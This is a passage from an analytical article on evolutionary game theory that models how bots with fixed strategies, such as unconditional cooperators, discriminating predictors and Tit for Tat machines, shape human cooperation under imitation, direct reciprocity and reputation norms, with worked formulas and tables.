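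That assumption may not hold, because a machine's costs and interests differ from a person's, so what works for it may not work for her. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* makes a similar point about people, arguing that imitation is less plausible when one player's best strategy may serve another badly, for instance because they have different partners. It instead uses introspection dynamics, in which a player judges an alternative strategy by what it would earn her, regardless of how well others do. If that comparison follows the Fermi formula, the cooperating share in a large donation-game population is 1/(1 + exp(βc)), or 27% at βc = 1, and fixed cooperators have no effect on it. In the snowdrift game, fixed cooperators lower the share at every β above zero, but when y = 0.1 it falls only from 50% to about 49% at β = 1 and 47% at β = 10.

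A difference in roles can limit copying too. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models separate populations of proposers, who make offers, and receivers, who set the lowest offer they will accept. Machines that always propose fairly encourage fairness only among human proposers, and under strong selection they don't affect proposers either. We would expect receivers to be unaffected if people copy only others in their own role, because a receiver can't learn which offers to refuse from a machine that only makes them.

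### How closely do people follow payoffs?

Whether real populations fall above or below the crossover depends on the strength of selection, which has to be measured. Masuda relies mainly on an experiment by Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, in which people played on a virtual lattice, each interacting with their immediate neighbours. The researchers used the many situations that arose to work out how people change strategy. Masuda reports that participants failed to imitate the best performer about 30% of the time. He takes this as a sign of relatively weak selection, but concedes that the same experiment counts against the extremely weak selection that many theorists assume.

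As a rough conversion of the 30%, suppose that people copy the better of two strategies 70% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.5. The Fermi rule then gives a β of about 1.7, well below the snowdrift crossover at 4, so machines would raise human cooperation. In the donation game, however, if the 70% applies to a payoff difference of c, machines would have to make up 57% of the population before everyone cooperated. The figure also fits poorly with Masuda's preferred w = 0.1. With T = 2, odds of 7 to 3 between the fittest and the least fit player require w = 0.4, and the temptation that 5 machines per 100 people can overcome then falls from 1.5 to 1.125. These conversions are crude because following the best of several neighbours is not the same as comparing two players, and the payoff differences in the experiment may not match those in the models.

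The 30% may not measure imitation. In a follow-up with human players, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found that about 75% of choices matched the previous move of the most successful neighbour, and that this share grew during the game. But the most successful neighbour had almost always defected, so anyone who defected looked like an imitator, even if they had ignored their neighbours' scores and had simply grown tired of losing money.

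*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) gives a more recent estimate, based on public goods games (games in which each member decides how much to pay into a common pot) in 134 Honduran villages. Its model sorts players into high and low contributors and simulates groups of five over ten rounds under a version of the Fermi rule. The best fit has an imitation intensity of about 0.50 and a tilt of about −0.51, where a negative tilt means that low contributors are more attractive to copy. The paper describes this tilt as slight. The fitted model reproduces the decline in contributions over time but does not fully account for how persistently low contributors stay low. Neither number can serve as β in the formulas above, because the tilt was fitted to people's changes of behaviour and not to the payoffs they received. Still, the fit suggests that people often move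 towards the less profitable behaviour, which the copying effect requires.

None of these estimates concerns machines. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which people played repeatedly with a pre-programmed partner, described to them as either a bot or a human. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that, with this description held constant, the odds of cooperating were 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated as with one that chose at random. Participants may have been copying the partner or, equally, returning its help, which cannot happen in a model of one-off encounters.

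## Machines that help everyone compared with machines that help only cooperators

A discriminating machine predicts what its partner will do in a single encounter and makes the same move, so it helps cooperators without subsidizing defectors. But it also gives defectors no cooperation to copy. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Booker and colleagues compared this machine, which they call Discriminatory AI, with one that always cooperates. They found that machines that always cooperate produce more human cooperation under weak selection, while discriminating machines produce more under strong selection.

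### The copying factor and the payoff factor

The model has N people and M machines in a well-mixed population, and people copy strategies by the Fermi rule. Booker and colleagues also include a machine that always defects. The donation-game values are in brackets.

| Machine | A cooperator gets | A defector gets | Whom it can convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cooperator | R (b − c) | T (b) | Defectors, to cooperation |
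| Discriminating machine | R (b − c) | P (0) | Nobody |
| Machine that always defects | S (−c) | P (0) | Cooperators, to defection |

Booker and colleagues assume that people switch strategy at random, but so rarely that the new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next switch. The population then spends almost all its time with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. They measure cooperation as the share of time that everyone cooperates. This share is r/(1 + r), where r is the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, divided by the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators.

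To find r, suppose k people cooperate. Divide the probability that the next update adds a cooperator by the probability that it removes one. With fixed cooperators this ratio is

(k + M)/k × exp(β × payoff gap),

because defectors can copy k + M cooperators, while only k cooperators can switch to defection. Multiplying the ratios for every k from 1 to N − 1 gives

r = G × exp(βF), with G = (N − 1 + M)! / ((N − 1)! M!),

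where F is the sum of the payoff gaps. G contains the whole copying effect and F the whole payoff effect. One fixed cooperator among 100 people gives G = 100, which at β = 0 means full cooperation 99% of the time. Thirty of them give a G of about 2 × 10²⁹.

With discriminating machines G is 1, because people never learn a new strategy from them. Their advantage is in F, since each one pays a defector P where a fixed cooperator would pay T. This makes F larger by M(N − 1)(T − P)/(N + M − 1). The two kinds of machine do equally well when β times this amount equals ln G, so the crossover is at

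β* = (N + M − 1) ln G / [M(N − 1)(T − P)].

Below β*, fixed cooperators produce more cooperation, and above it discriminating machines do.

The machine that always defects is a useful check on this split. In the donation game, it produces the same payoff gap as a fixed cooperator, because a cooperator loses c to either one. Only the copying factor differs. It is 1/G for the machine that always defects, so the two machines have opposite effects on human cooperation at β = 0. (The preprint's formula for this factor has (M + 1)! where M! belongs.)

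### The crossover in numbers

Discriminating machines favour cooperation in the donation game only if there are enough of them. A cooperator gains b − c from each machine but loses c on each person, and the payoff gap is positive when

M > 1 + cN/(b − c).

With 100 people and c = 1, this means more than 26 machines if b = 5 and more than 101 if b = 2.

Take 100 people, 30 machines, b = 5 and c = 1. The payoff gap is about +0.12 with discriminating machines and −1.04 with fixed cooperators. The model then gives these shares of time in full cooperation:

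| Selection strength β | Fixed cooperators | Discriminating machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.59 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.65 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The crossover is at β = 0.59, where both machines do almost perfectly. Fixed cooperators lose their majority at about 0.66, and by 0.7 they have almost no effect by this measure. The fall is steep because F adds up 99 payoff gaps, so a small increase in β changes r greatly. Discriminating machines do worst when selection is weak, because people then barely respond to the payoff advantage these machines give cooperators.

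A comparison of the two machines needs the levels of cooperation as well as the ranking, because the better machine may still produce almost no cooperation. With 10 machines and b = 2, the crossover formula gives β* = 1.73. But fixed cooperators already lose their majority at β = 0.31, and 10 discriminating machines are far short of the 102 needed. At β = 2, the formula gives full cooperation about 10⁻⁷² of the time with discriminating machines and 10⁻⁷⁴ with fixed cooperators. The first figure is about 140 times the second, but neither population would ever cooperate in practice.

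### Universal defection does not last when people can copy the machines

A more basic problem with the near-zero figures for fixed cooperators is that the calculation assumes people leave universal defection only through a random switch. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, which uses the same method, states the assumption that once everyone has the same strategy, imitation cannot change it. This assumption fails if people can also copy a machine that does something different.

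Suppose all 100 people defect and 30 machines are fixed cooperators, with β = 1 and b = 5. In each update, the learner picks a machine as role model with probability 30/130 and then copies it with probability 0.26. Someone therefore starts cooperating about once every 17 updates, even without random switching. Cooperation also rises from zero in the equation for infinite populations that Booker and colleagues derive in the same preprint.

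Cooperation then rises until as many people stop cooperating as start. A large population settles at the level given by the balance formula from the previous section, x = y/(exp(βc) − 1), with y = 0.3.

| Selection strength β | Time in full cooperation, by the model's method | Cooperation among people at the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 30% |
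| 1 | under 0.1% | 17% |

The method underestimates how well fixed cooperators work at β = 0.7 and above, and overestimates it at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, a population of 100 that has settled near the balance eventually drifts to full cooperation, but this takes over a million updates on average. The method assumes that random switches are even rarer. If people try defection more often than that, the population spends much of its time with about half its members cooperating.

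Taking the assumption of rare switches literally changes the result. With fixed cooperators present, full cooperation is the only state the population cannot leave by imitation, so the share of time spent there approaches 100% at any β as random switches become rarer. At β = 1, the population would need more than 10²⁰ updates to get there. The model's result is therefore 0%, 17% or 100%, depending on how one treats universal defection and how long one waits. An observer would see the 17% figure. In scale-free network simulations by Booker and colleagues, fixed cooperators also do a little to prevent complete defection under strong selection.

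This changes the comparison between the two machines. In a large population with discriminating machines, the payoff gap in the donation game is αb − c, where α is the machines' share of everyone. Cooperation takes over if α is larger than c/b and dies out if it is smaller, whatever the selection strength. There are then two cases:

- If α is larger than c/b, discriminating machines bring full cooperation at every β above zero. Fixed cooperators match them only while selection is weak. In the example with 30 machines and b = 5, they match them up to β = 0.26, and above that they do worse.
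- If α is smaller than c/b, discriminating machines achieve nothing in the long run, and fixed cooperators do better at every β. With 10 machines and b = 2, human cooperation settles at about 6% for β = 1 and 1.6% for β = 2. The crossover at 1.73 disappears.

Discriminating machines are therefore better under strong selection only if there are enough of them. If there are too few, machines that always cooperate still do slightly better, though there is little cooperation.

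In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the payoff gap also depends on how many people already cooperate. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, discriminating machines start to produce cooperation when they make up a third of the population, and everyone cooperates once they make up half. Between those two shares, cooperators and defectors coexist. With T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, there is a tipping point instead. If machines make up 20% of the population, cooperation spreads only when more than 62.5% of people initially cooperate.

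### If people can tell machines from humans

The crossover also moves if people can identify machines and ignore their payoffs, which Zimmaro and colleagues found raises cooperation. Suppose people copy a fixed cooperator with probability one half, whatever it earns, but still compare payoffs with each other. With 30 machines and b = 5, the original method then puts the crossover at β = 0.80 instead of 0.59, and fixed cooperators keep their majority up to β = 0.95 instead of 0.66.

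Identification could just as easily have the opposite effect. If people recognize machines and refuse to treat them as role models, G falls to 1 for fixed cooperators too. Discriminating machines are then better at every β above zero, because the two types differ only in that fixed cooperators give defectors higher payoffs.

Discriminating machines have a different weakness, which does not appear in the model because people there have only two strategies. A person who can recognize a machine could cooperate with machines and defect against people. In the example, if everyone else cooperates, someone who always cooperates averages 4, someone who always defects averages 3.84, and someone who cooperates only with machines averages 4.77. This last strategy would spread, and cooperation between people would disappear while every machine still recorded its partners as cooperative. Discriminating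 machines can support cooperation between people only if people treat machines and other people the same way.

Discriminating machines might do even better if people could watch them help others. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations* includes this possibility in its Ultimatum Game, which is played between proposers and receivers. Its discriminating machines make a fair offer only to receivers who would reject anything less, and human proposers see a machine as fair with a probability equal to the share of receivers who demand fairness.

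The same assumption would change little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If k of N people cooperate, onlookers see a machine cooperate with probability k/N. The machines then multiply the numbers of cooperating and defecting role models by the same factor, 1 + M/N, so G is still 1. Change happens faster but in the same direction. The effect is stronger in the Ultimatum Game because the machines pass receivers' demands on to the people making offers.

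At β = 100, the fairness study reports that full fairness takes about 8 discriminating proposers, compared with 58 machines that act as receivers and always demand a fair offer. Working through its formulas with logarithms gives about 13 and 76. The probabilities of leaving the fair or the unfair state are so small at this β that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the result to 1 when it subtracts them from 1, which may explain the reported numbers. Either way, far fewer discriminating machines are needed. Their success also depends more on the payoffs. The study found almost complete fairness in about 50% of the settings it tried with discriminating machines, and in about 88% with unconditional ones. It allowed up to 200 machines in the unconditional trials but only 100 in the discriminating ones, so part of the difference may come from these limits.

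### What prediction errors do

Booker and colleagues assume that a discriminating machine always predicts correctly. They write that their appendix covers imperfect prediction, but the preprint's appendices contain only additional results and a variant in which people respond differently to machines' payoffs. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations* makes the same assumption and leaves prediction errors to future work.

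A machine that helps only cooperators has to predict who will cooperate, and a one-shot encounter gives it little information for doing so. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes earlier models of intention recognition that used current signals of intent together with experience from previous one-on-one play. A machine meeting a stranger has no such experience. Booker and colleagues suggest that it might use the person's reputation, but someone must have observed and recorded what the person did before. If the machine relies on signals, defectors have a reason to fake them, since they gain b from each machine they deceive.

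The effect of errors in the donation game follows directly from the payoffs. Suppose the machine misjudges its partner with probability e. A cooperator then receives b with probability 1 − e and always pays c, while a defector receives b with probability e. The cooperator's advantage from meeting a machine falls from b − c to b(1 − 2e) − c, and the condition for a positive payoff gap becomes

M > (cN + b − c) / (b(1 − 2e) − c).

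For 100 people and c = 1, this gives the following minimum numbers of machines:

| Error rate | b = 5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 102 |
| 5% | 30 | 127 |
| 10% | 35 | 169 |
| 20% | 53 | 506 |
| 30% | 105 | no number is enough |
| 40% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

With the 30 machines in the earlier example, cooperators keep their advantage under strong selection only up to an error rate of about 5%. Beyond that, defectors earn more than cooperators again. When b is only twice c, a machine that is right 75% of the time gives cooperators no advantage. Accuracy matters most when cooperation is least valuable, which is also when the model requires the most machines.

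A machine that refuses a cooperator by mistake has the same effect on payoffs as one that helps a defector by mistake. The two errors affect copying differently, because the first sets an example of defection and the second sets an example of cooperation. If both errors are equally common, their effects on copying cancel in the formula for r, and G remains 1.

If the machine's only errors are helping defectors, those errors can increase cooperation. With 30 machines and b = 5, raising the chance of helping a defector from 0 to 5% raises G from 1 to about 755 and shrinks the payoff gap from 0.12 to 0.07. At β = 0.1, the share of time in full cooperation rises from 77% to 99.9%. A slightly lenient machine can therefore do better than a perfectly accurate one when selection is weak, because it combines most of the payoff effect of a discriminating machine with a little of the copying effect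 of a fixed cooperator. The fixed cooperator is the extreme case, since it helps every defector.

When the same players meet again, a cooperator who was wrongly refused help may retaliate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players sometimes make moves they didn't intend. It finds that inferring intentions helps against partners who reciprocate but hurts against exploitable ones, and that it fails at high noise when both players do it.

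### The cost of prediction

The model deducts nothing from a machine's payoff for making predictions. Adding a deduction would not change what people do, because they compare their own payoffs with those of the players they might copy, and nobody copies a discriminating machine. Whoever runs the machine would still have to pay for the predictions.

A fixed cooperator spends c in every encounter with a person. A discriminating machine spends c only on cooperators but must predict every partner's move. If each prediction costs d and a share x of people cooperate, the discriminating machine is cheaper when

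d < c(1 − x).

Prediction therefore saves money when there are many defectors to refuse. Once everyone cooperates, each prediction adds expense and there is no one left to refuse. The operator still cannot safely stop predicting, because defecting would become advantageous again if the machines helped everyone.

Booker and colleagues compare discriminating machines to third-party punishment, in which an outsider gives up some of their own payoff to penalize someone who wronged another person. They argue that a machine solves the problem of who will make this sacrifice. But refusing to help a defector in the donation game requires no sacrifice, because it saves c. The expense comes from working out whom to refuse, and *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations* warns that expenses of this kind can reduce social welfare even when the machines succeed in changing behaviour.

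## Repeated encounters: how unconditional helpers shield defectors from reciprocity

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can withhold help from a defector by remembering the previous encounter, without having to predict the other's move. People can then sustain cooperation without any machines, and machines that always cooperate can undermine it.

### How reciprocity makes defection unprofitable

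A Tit for Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. An Always Defect player defects in every round, while an Always Cooperate player, like a fixed cooperator, always cooperates. Tit for Tat won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) point out in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that it had the highest average score although it never beat an opponent head to head. A more lenient strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it.

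Suppose that a match lasts n rounds on average and that players don't know which round will be the last. (If they knew, they could safely defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first.) In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and n = 10, the player named on the left earns the following total per match:

| | Against Always Cooperate | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
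|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Tit for Tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always Defect | 30 | 3 | 0 |

A defector gets 3 from a Tit for Tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards, while two Tit for Tat players earn 20 each. Compared with defecting, playing Tit for Tat therefore earns 17 more against another Tit for Tat player and 1 less against a defector. If these are the only two strategies, Tit for Tat earns more on average once its share of the population exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. Below that share, Tit for Tat players meet each other too rarely to make up for the help they give defectors in first rounds.

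### The threshold with fixed cooperators

*Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations* uses the same payoffs for a population without machines. The thresholds below are for populations with machines. They are new calculations from these payoffs, not published results.

Let fixed cooperators make up a share α of everyone, and let a share x of the adaptive players use Tit for Tat while the rest always defect. Against a fixed cooperator, a Tit for Tat player never has a reason to retaliate and pays c in all n rounds. A defector receives the same help and pays nothing, so the reciprocator falls behind by nc. The average payoff of Tit for Tat minus that of Always Defect is

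(1 − α)[x(n − 1)(b − c) − c] − αnc.

Setting this to zero gives the share of Tit for Tat players needed to resist defection:

x* = [c + αnc/(1 − α)] / [(n − 1)(b − c)].

The table compares this threshold with the one for machines that always defect, which is c / [(1 − α)(n − 1)(b − c)].

| Machines as a share of everyone (α) | Reciprocators needed, fixed cooperators | Reciprocators needed, machines that always defect |
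|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

By this measure, a machine that always helps does more damage to reciprocity than one that never helps. A Tit for Tat player loses 1 to a defector before it stops helping. In a match with a machine that always helps, it scores 10 less than a defector would, because the defector exploits the machine in all ten rounds.

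The difference can outweigh the machines' help. Suppose that 20% of people start with Tit for Tat and that people copy only each other, following payoffs closely. Without machines, reciprocity spreads to everyone, and each person earns 20 per match. If fixed cooperators make up 30% of the population, defection spreads instead, and people earn 9 per match, all of it from the machines. If the same number of machines always defect, reciprocity still spreads, and people average 13.7 per match, more than they earn with machines that always cooperate.

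Above a certain share of fixed cooperators, even a population in which every person reciprocates cannot keep defectors out. That happens when x* reaches 1, at

α = 1 − nc / [(n − 1)b],

which is about 0.63 in the example. A single defector then earns more from the machines than she loses through everyone else's retaliation.

Without machines, a long enough match can bring the required share of reciprocators, x*, arbitrarily close to zero, but with machines that always cooperate, x* can't fall below αc / [(1 − α)(b − c)], which is 21% at α = 0.3. This is because a longer match also gives a defector more rounds in which to exploit the machines. Longer matches raise the upper limit on α only to 1 − c/b, or 0.67.

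### Machines that reciprocate

Now replace the fixed cooperators with machines that play Tit for Tat. They count as reciprocators, so the total share of reciprocators is α + (1 − α)x, and Tit for Tat earns more than Always Defect when

α + (1 − α)x > c / [(n − 1)(b − c)].

With the same payoffs, the right side is again 1/18, or about 5.6%. Once Tit for Tat machines exceed that share of the population, a person does better by reciprocating than by defecting, even if every other person defects. The same number of fixed cooperators would raise the share of reciprocators needed from 5.6% to 8.8%.

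A Tit for Tat machine also loses less to defectors, 1 per match compared with 10 for a fixed cooperator. It has to recognize a partner it has met before, but unlike a discriminating machine, it doesn't have to predict what a stranger will do.

Both thresholds leave out errors, chance, and people who always cooperate. The most serious omission is the copying effect, which again depends on weak selection. In the example with 30% fixed cooperators and 20% of people reciprocating, a defector earns 9.4 per match and a machine earns 3.2. Under the Fermi rule, a defector who compares herself with a machine copies it with probability 0.35 at β = 0.1 but only 0.002 at β = 1.

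Even when people copy a machine that always cooperates, they learn to help everyone, including defectors. Cooperation among people rises while the copying lasts, but the threat of retaliation that makes defection unprofitable gets no stronger. People who copy a Tit for Tat machine learn to reciprocate, so the copying effect and the payoff effect work in the same direction once there are enough of these machines.

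### Drift towards Always Cooperate

Unconditional cooperators were a known problem for reciprocity long before anyone modelled them as machines. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) followed finite populations of Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate players. The populations cycled from Always Defect to Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate, and then back to Always Defect.

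The usual explanation for the second step is drift, meaning random change in the shares of strategies that earn the same payoff. Where nobody defects, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate players behave identically and earn the same, so Always Cooperate can become common by chance. But according to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025), Tit for Tat players' payoffs are reduced in the 2005 model because their strategy is more complex, which gives Always Cooperate an advantage over them.

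If people copy fixed cooperators, this drift can also become a steady shift away from reciprocity. Among reciprocators and fixed cooperators, everyone earns 20 per match, so under the Fermi rule a learner compared with a player using a different strategy adopts that strategy with probability one half, whatever the selection strength. Tit for Tat players can become unconditional by copying a machine, but machines never switch to Tit for Tat. After each person has had an average of t chances to update, a share exp(−αt/2) of people still reciprocate.

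Defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators, human and machine combined, make up 63% of the population. The machines bring the collapse of cooperation closer by counting toward that 63% themselves and by converting people into unconditional cooperators.

| Fixed cooperators as a share of everyone | People who must stop retaliating before defectors can invade | Updates per person until then |
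|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | no steady push, only chance |
| 0.1 | 59% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 47% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 1 |

These times are probably too short for real populations, because the model assumes that a learner copies a whole strategy, including how it would respond to a defection that hasn't happened. Where everyone cooperates, an observer can't see that response. A person who imitates a machine's friendly behaviour may well still retaliate when someone exploits her, in which case she hasn't become an unconditional cooperator.

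Fixed cooperators also make it harder for cooperation to return after a collapse, because they raise the number of reciprocators needed to start the recovery. In the cycle that Imhof and colleagues describe, the long-run average population can consist entirely of Tit for Tat players, but only if reciprocators re-establish themselves after each collapse.

### Compliance and extortion

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found a similar cycle in a much larger set of strategies. They studied players who can impose a fixed linear relation between their own payoff and their partner's. An extortioner never earns less than the partner, and might take twice as much. A compliant player gives the partner no reason to defect, but never earns more than the partner. In the donation game, Tit for Tat and moderately forgiving versions of it are compliant.

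Large populations tended to settle on compliant strategies, which were vulnerable only when altruists such as Always Cooperate players entered by drift. Selfish strategies could then spread by exploiting the altruists. Populations returned to cooperation through extortion. An extortioner among defectors earns the same payoff as they do, so extortion can spread by drift, and once it is common, more cooperative strategies do better. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation.

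Fixed cooperators would interfere with this escape route too. If b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner who insists on earning twice as much as her partner has to help a fixed cooperator in five rounds out of seven. She earns about 2.3 per round, while a defector earns 3. Both earn nothing in a population of defectors without machines, but adding machines puts the extortioner behind, so selection works against the strategy that would have led the population out of defection. This follows from the payoffs alone, since the simulations contained no fixed agents.

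Extortion is also less profitable against people than the theory suggests. The 2018 review by Hilbe and colleagues describes experiments in which people played a computer program without knowing what it was. An extortionate program outscored every human opponent, but a generous one earned more on average, because people were reluctant to cooperate fully with a partner who always came out ahead.

How much cooperation these models predict depends on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen show that models with only Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate predict too much cooperation compared with models that include every strategy that responds to the partner's last move. In an earlier paper, *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), they found that cooperation also falls under other plausible assumptions about which new strategies players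 try. Reciprocity without machines may therefore be more fragile than the 5.6% threshold implies.

### Errors and forgiveness

Tit for Tat has a second weakness, which appears when players make mistakes. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. A second mistake can restore cooperation or leave both defecting until another mistake occurs. If each move goes wrong with probability e, a player cooperates in round t with probability

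½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t.

When two Tit for Tat players each make errors 1% of the time, the chance that a given player cooperates is 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. In a very long match it approaches one half, however small the error rate is. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the resulting payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4 per round, which in the donation game is half the payoff from mutual cooperation. Accidental errors also lowered cooperation in experiments where people played with a strict Tit for Tat partner (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*).

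One remedy is Generous Tit for Tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. At a 1% error rate, two such players cooperate in about 92% of moves over a long match if q is 0.1, and in 97% if q is one third. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that some generosity repairs the damage from errors without exposing a player to exploitation.

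The safe amount follows from a comparison of two payoffs. In a long match, a defector receives help in a share q of the rounds and earns qb per round, while two generous players earn about b − c. Defection doesn't pay as long as

q < 1 − c/b,

which is two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. If fixed cooperators make up a share α of the population, a defector also gets b from them in every round, and the limit becomes

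q < (1 − c/b − α) / (1 − α).

The maximum level of forgiveness that people can show each other falls as the share of fixed cooperators, α, rises. It is 0.63 at α = 0.1, 0.52 at α = 0.3 and 0.33 at α = 0.5. A population can tolerate only so much help going to defectors, and every fixed cooperator provides some of that help, which leaves less room for people to forgive each other.

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift corrects mistakes differently. A player repeats her last move if it earned her a high payoff (T or R) and switches if it earned her a low one (P or S). After an accidental defection, two such players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation, so at a 1% error rate they cooperate in about 97% of moves. But a player who always defects can exploit the strategy in every second round.

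Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players also exploit unconditional cooperators. If one of them defects against an unconditional cooperator by accident, she earns the temptation payoff T and keeps defecting until another error makes her stop. Over a long match, she defects half of the time. This protects the population from drifting toward unconditional cooperation, because unconditional cooperators earn less than she does. But it also means that machines that always cooperate reduce human cooperation even where no defectors exist. If every human plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and these machines make up 30% of the population, humans cooperate in only about 85% of their moves.

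The next table gives the share of adaptive players who must use each strategy to resist Always Defect, for long matches with rare errors, b = 3 and c = 1. The shares are again based on payoffs alone.

| Fixed cooperators as a share of everyone | Tit for Tat | Generous, q = 0.1 | Generous, q = 1/3 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 12% | 33% | 56% |
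| 0.3 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

Strict Tit for Tat needs the fewest players when there are no machines, but at α = 0.3 a little forgiveness works better. Tit for Tat players must then earn enough from each other to offset what defectors take from the machines, and their repeated retaliation against each other halves those earnings. Too much forgiveness is worse than none because it adds to the help defectors already get.

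Errors also help Always Cooperate spread among Tit for Tat players. An Always Cooperate player avoids the feuds that errors start, so she earns more among Tit for Tat players than they earn with each other. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) find in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that she easily invades them, and that defectors then undermine the cooperators. Imhof and colleagues (2007) show that in large populations with rare errors and rare mutations, Tit for Tat wins completely if its only rival is Always Defect, but Always Defect wins completely once Always Cooperate is also available.

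If players can also choose Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, that strategy wins as long as b is more than twice c. Tit for Tat disappears in the long run but helps by breaking up populations of defectors. Generous Tit for Tat matters mainly near that threshold. With b = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.1, Generous Tit for Tat makes up 67% of the long-run distribution and Always Defect 30%. Without Generous Tit for Tat, Always Defect makes up 92%.

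The requirement that b exceed 2c comes from comparing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with Always Defect. With fixed cooperators in the population, the same comparison requires

b/c > 1 + 1/(1 − α),

or about 2.4 at α = 0.3 and 3 at α = 0.5. Fixed cooperators therefore threaten even the most robust of these strategies when helping is only moderately worthwhile.

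## Reputation: what happens when machines help people in bad standing

Direct retaliation works only if the same two people meet again. Where they rarely do, people can still practice indirect reciprocity by refusing to help a defector if they know how she has treated others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes this from direct reciprocity, which relies on a person's own memory rather than the collective memory of a group.

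In the standard model, each donation game has a donor, who decides whether to help, and a recipient. Observers then label the donor good or bad, using a rule called a social norm. Discriminators help only recipients labelled good. The four most studied norms all count it as good to help a recipient in good standing and bad to refuse, but they differ on how to judge donors whose recipients are in bad standing.

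| Norm | A donor who helps someone in bad standing is | A donor who refuses someone in bad standing is | Cooperation without machines, b = 5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |
| Stern Judging | bad | good | 96% |

The percentages come from a model of 100 people in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). Everyone in the model sees the same labels, and the error rate is 1%.

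Image Score does poorly because a discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses her own good standing. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the norm's Achilles heel, since helping the defector would erode the discrimination that cooperation requires. Under Shunning, anyone who meets a person in bad standing gets a bad label whether they help or refuse, so bad labels spread. Under Stern Judging, the donor always has one move that earns a good label, as *Stern-Judging* points out. Researchers still disagree about which norm is best. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes another, Staying, under which a donor's label doesn't change if the recipient is in bad standing.

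### One encounter under two norms

Suppose b = 2 and c = 1. Ana refused to help someone in good standing, so observers label her bad. Now she needs help, and the donor is either Ben, who is a discriminator, or a fixed cooperator.

Under Image Score, Ben keeps his 1 when he refuses to help Ana, a defector, but observers label him bad for refusing. The next discriminator he meets will therefore refuse him too. When the machine helps Ana, it gives up 1, she receives 2, and the machine stays in good standing because it helped.

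Under Stern Judging, observers approve when Ben refuses to help Ana, and they label the machine bad for helping her. The next discriminator to meet the machine can refuse it, save 1 and keep a good label. But Ana still has her 2, and the machine keeps helping despite its bad label, so her incentive to defect is no weaker than before.

A machine that always helps is in bad standing more often when it meets more defectors. Under Stern Judging, if half of the people discriminate, half defect and nobody makes mistakes, the machine is in bad standing a third of the time. If everyone discriminates, it never meets anyone in bad standing, so it stays in good standing.

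### How much a bad label costs

Let fixed cooperators make up a share α of everyone, and let a share d of the people be discriminators. Assume that each player gives once and receives once per round on average, that labels reflect the latest act, and that everyone sees the same labels. A person in good standing gets help from machines and discriminators. A person in bad standing gets it only from machines. Good standing is therefore worth

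b(1 − α)d

per round. (People who always cooperate help everyone alike, so they don't affect this difference.)

A discriminator and a defector behave differently only when the recipient is in good standing. The discriminator then pays c and gets a good label, while the defector pays nothing and gets a bad one. All four norms treat this case the same way, so under each of them discriminators earn more than defectors when

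d > c / [b(1 − α)].

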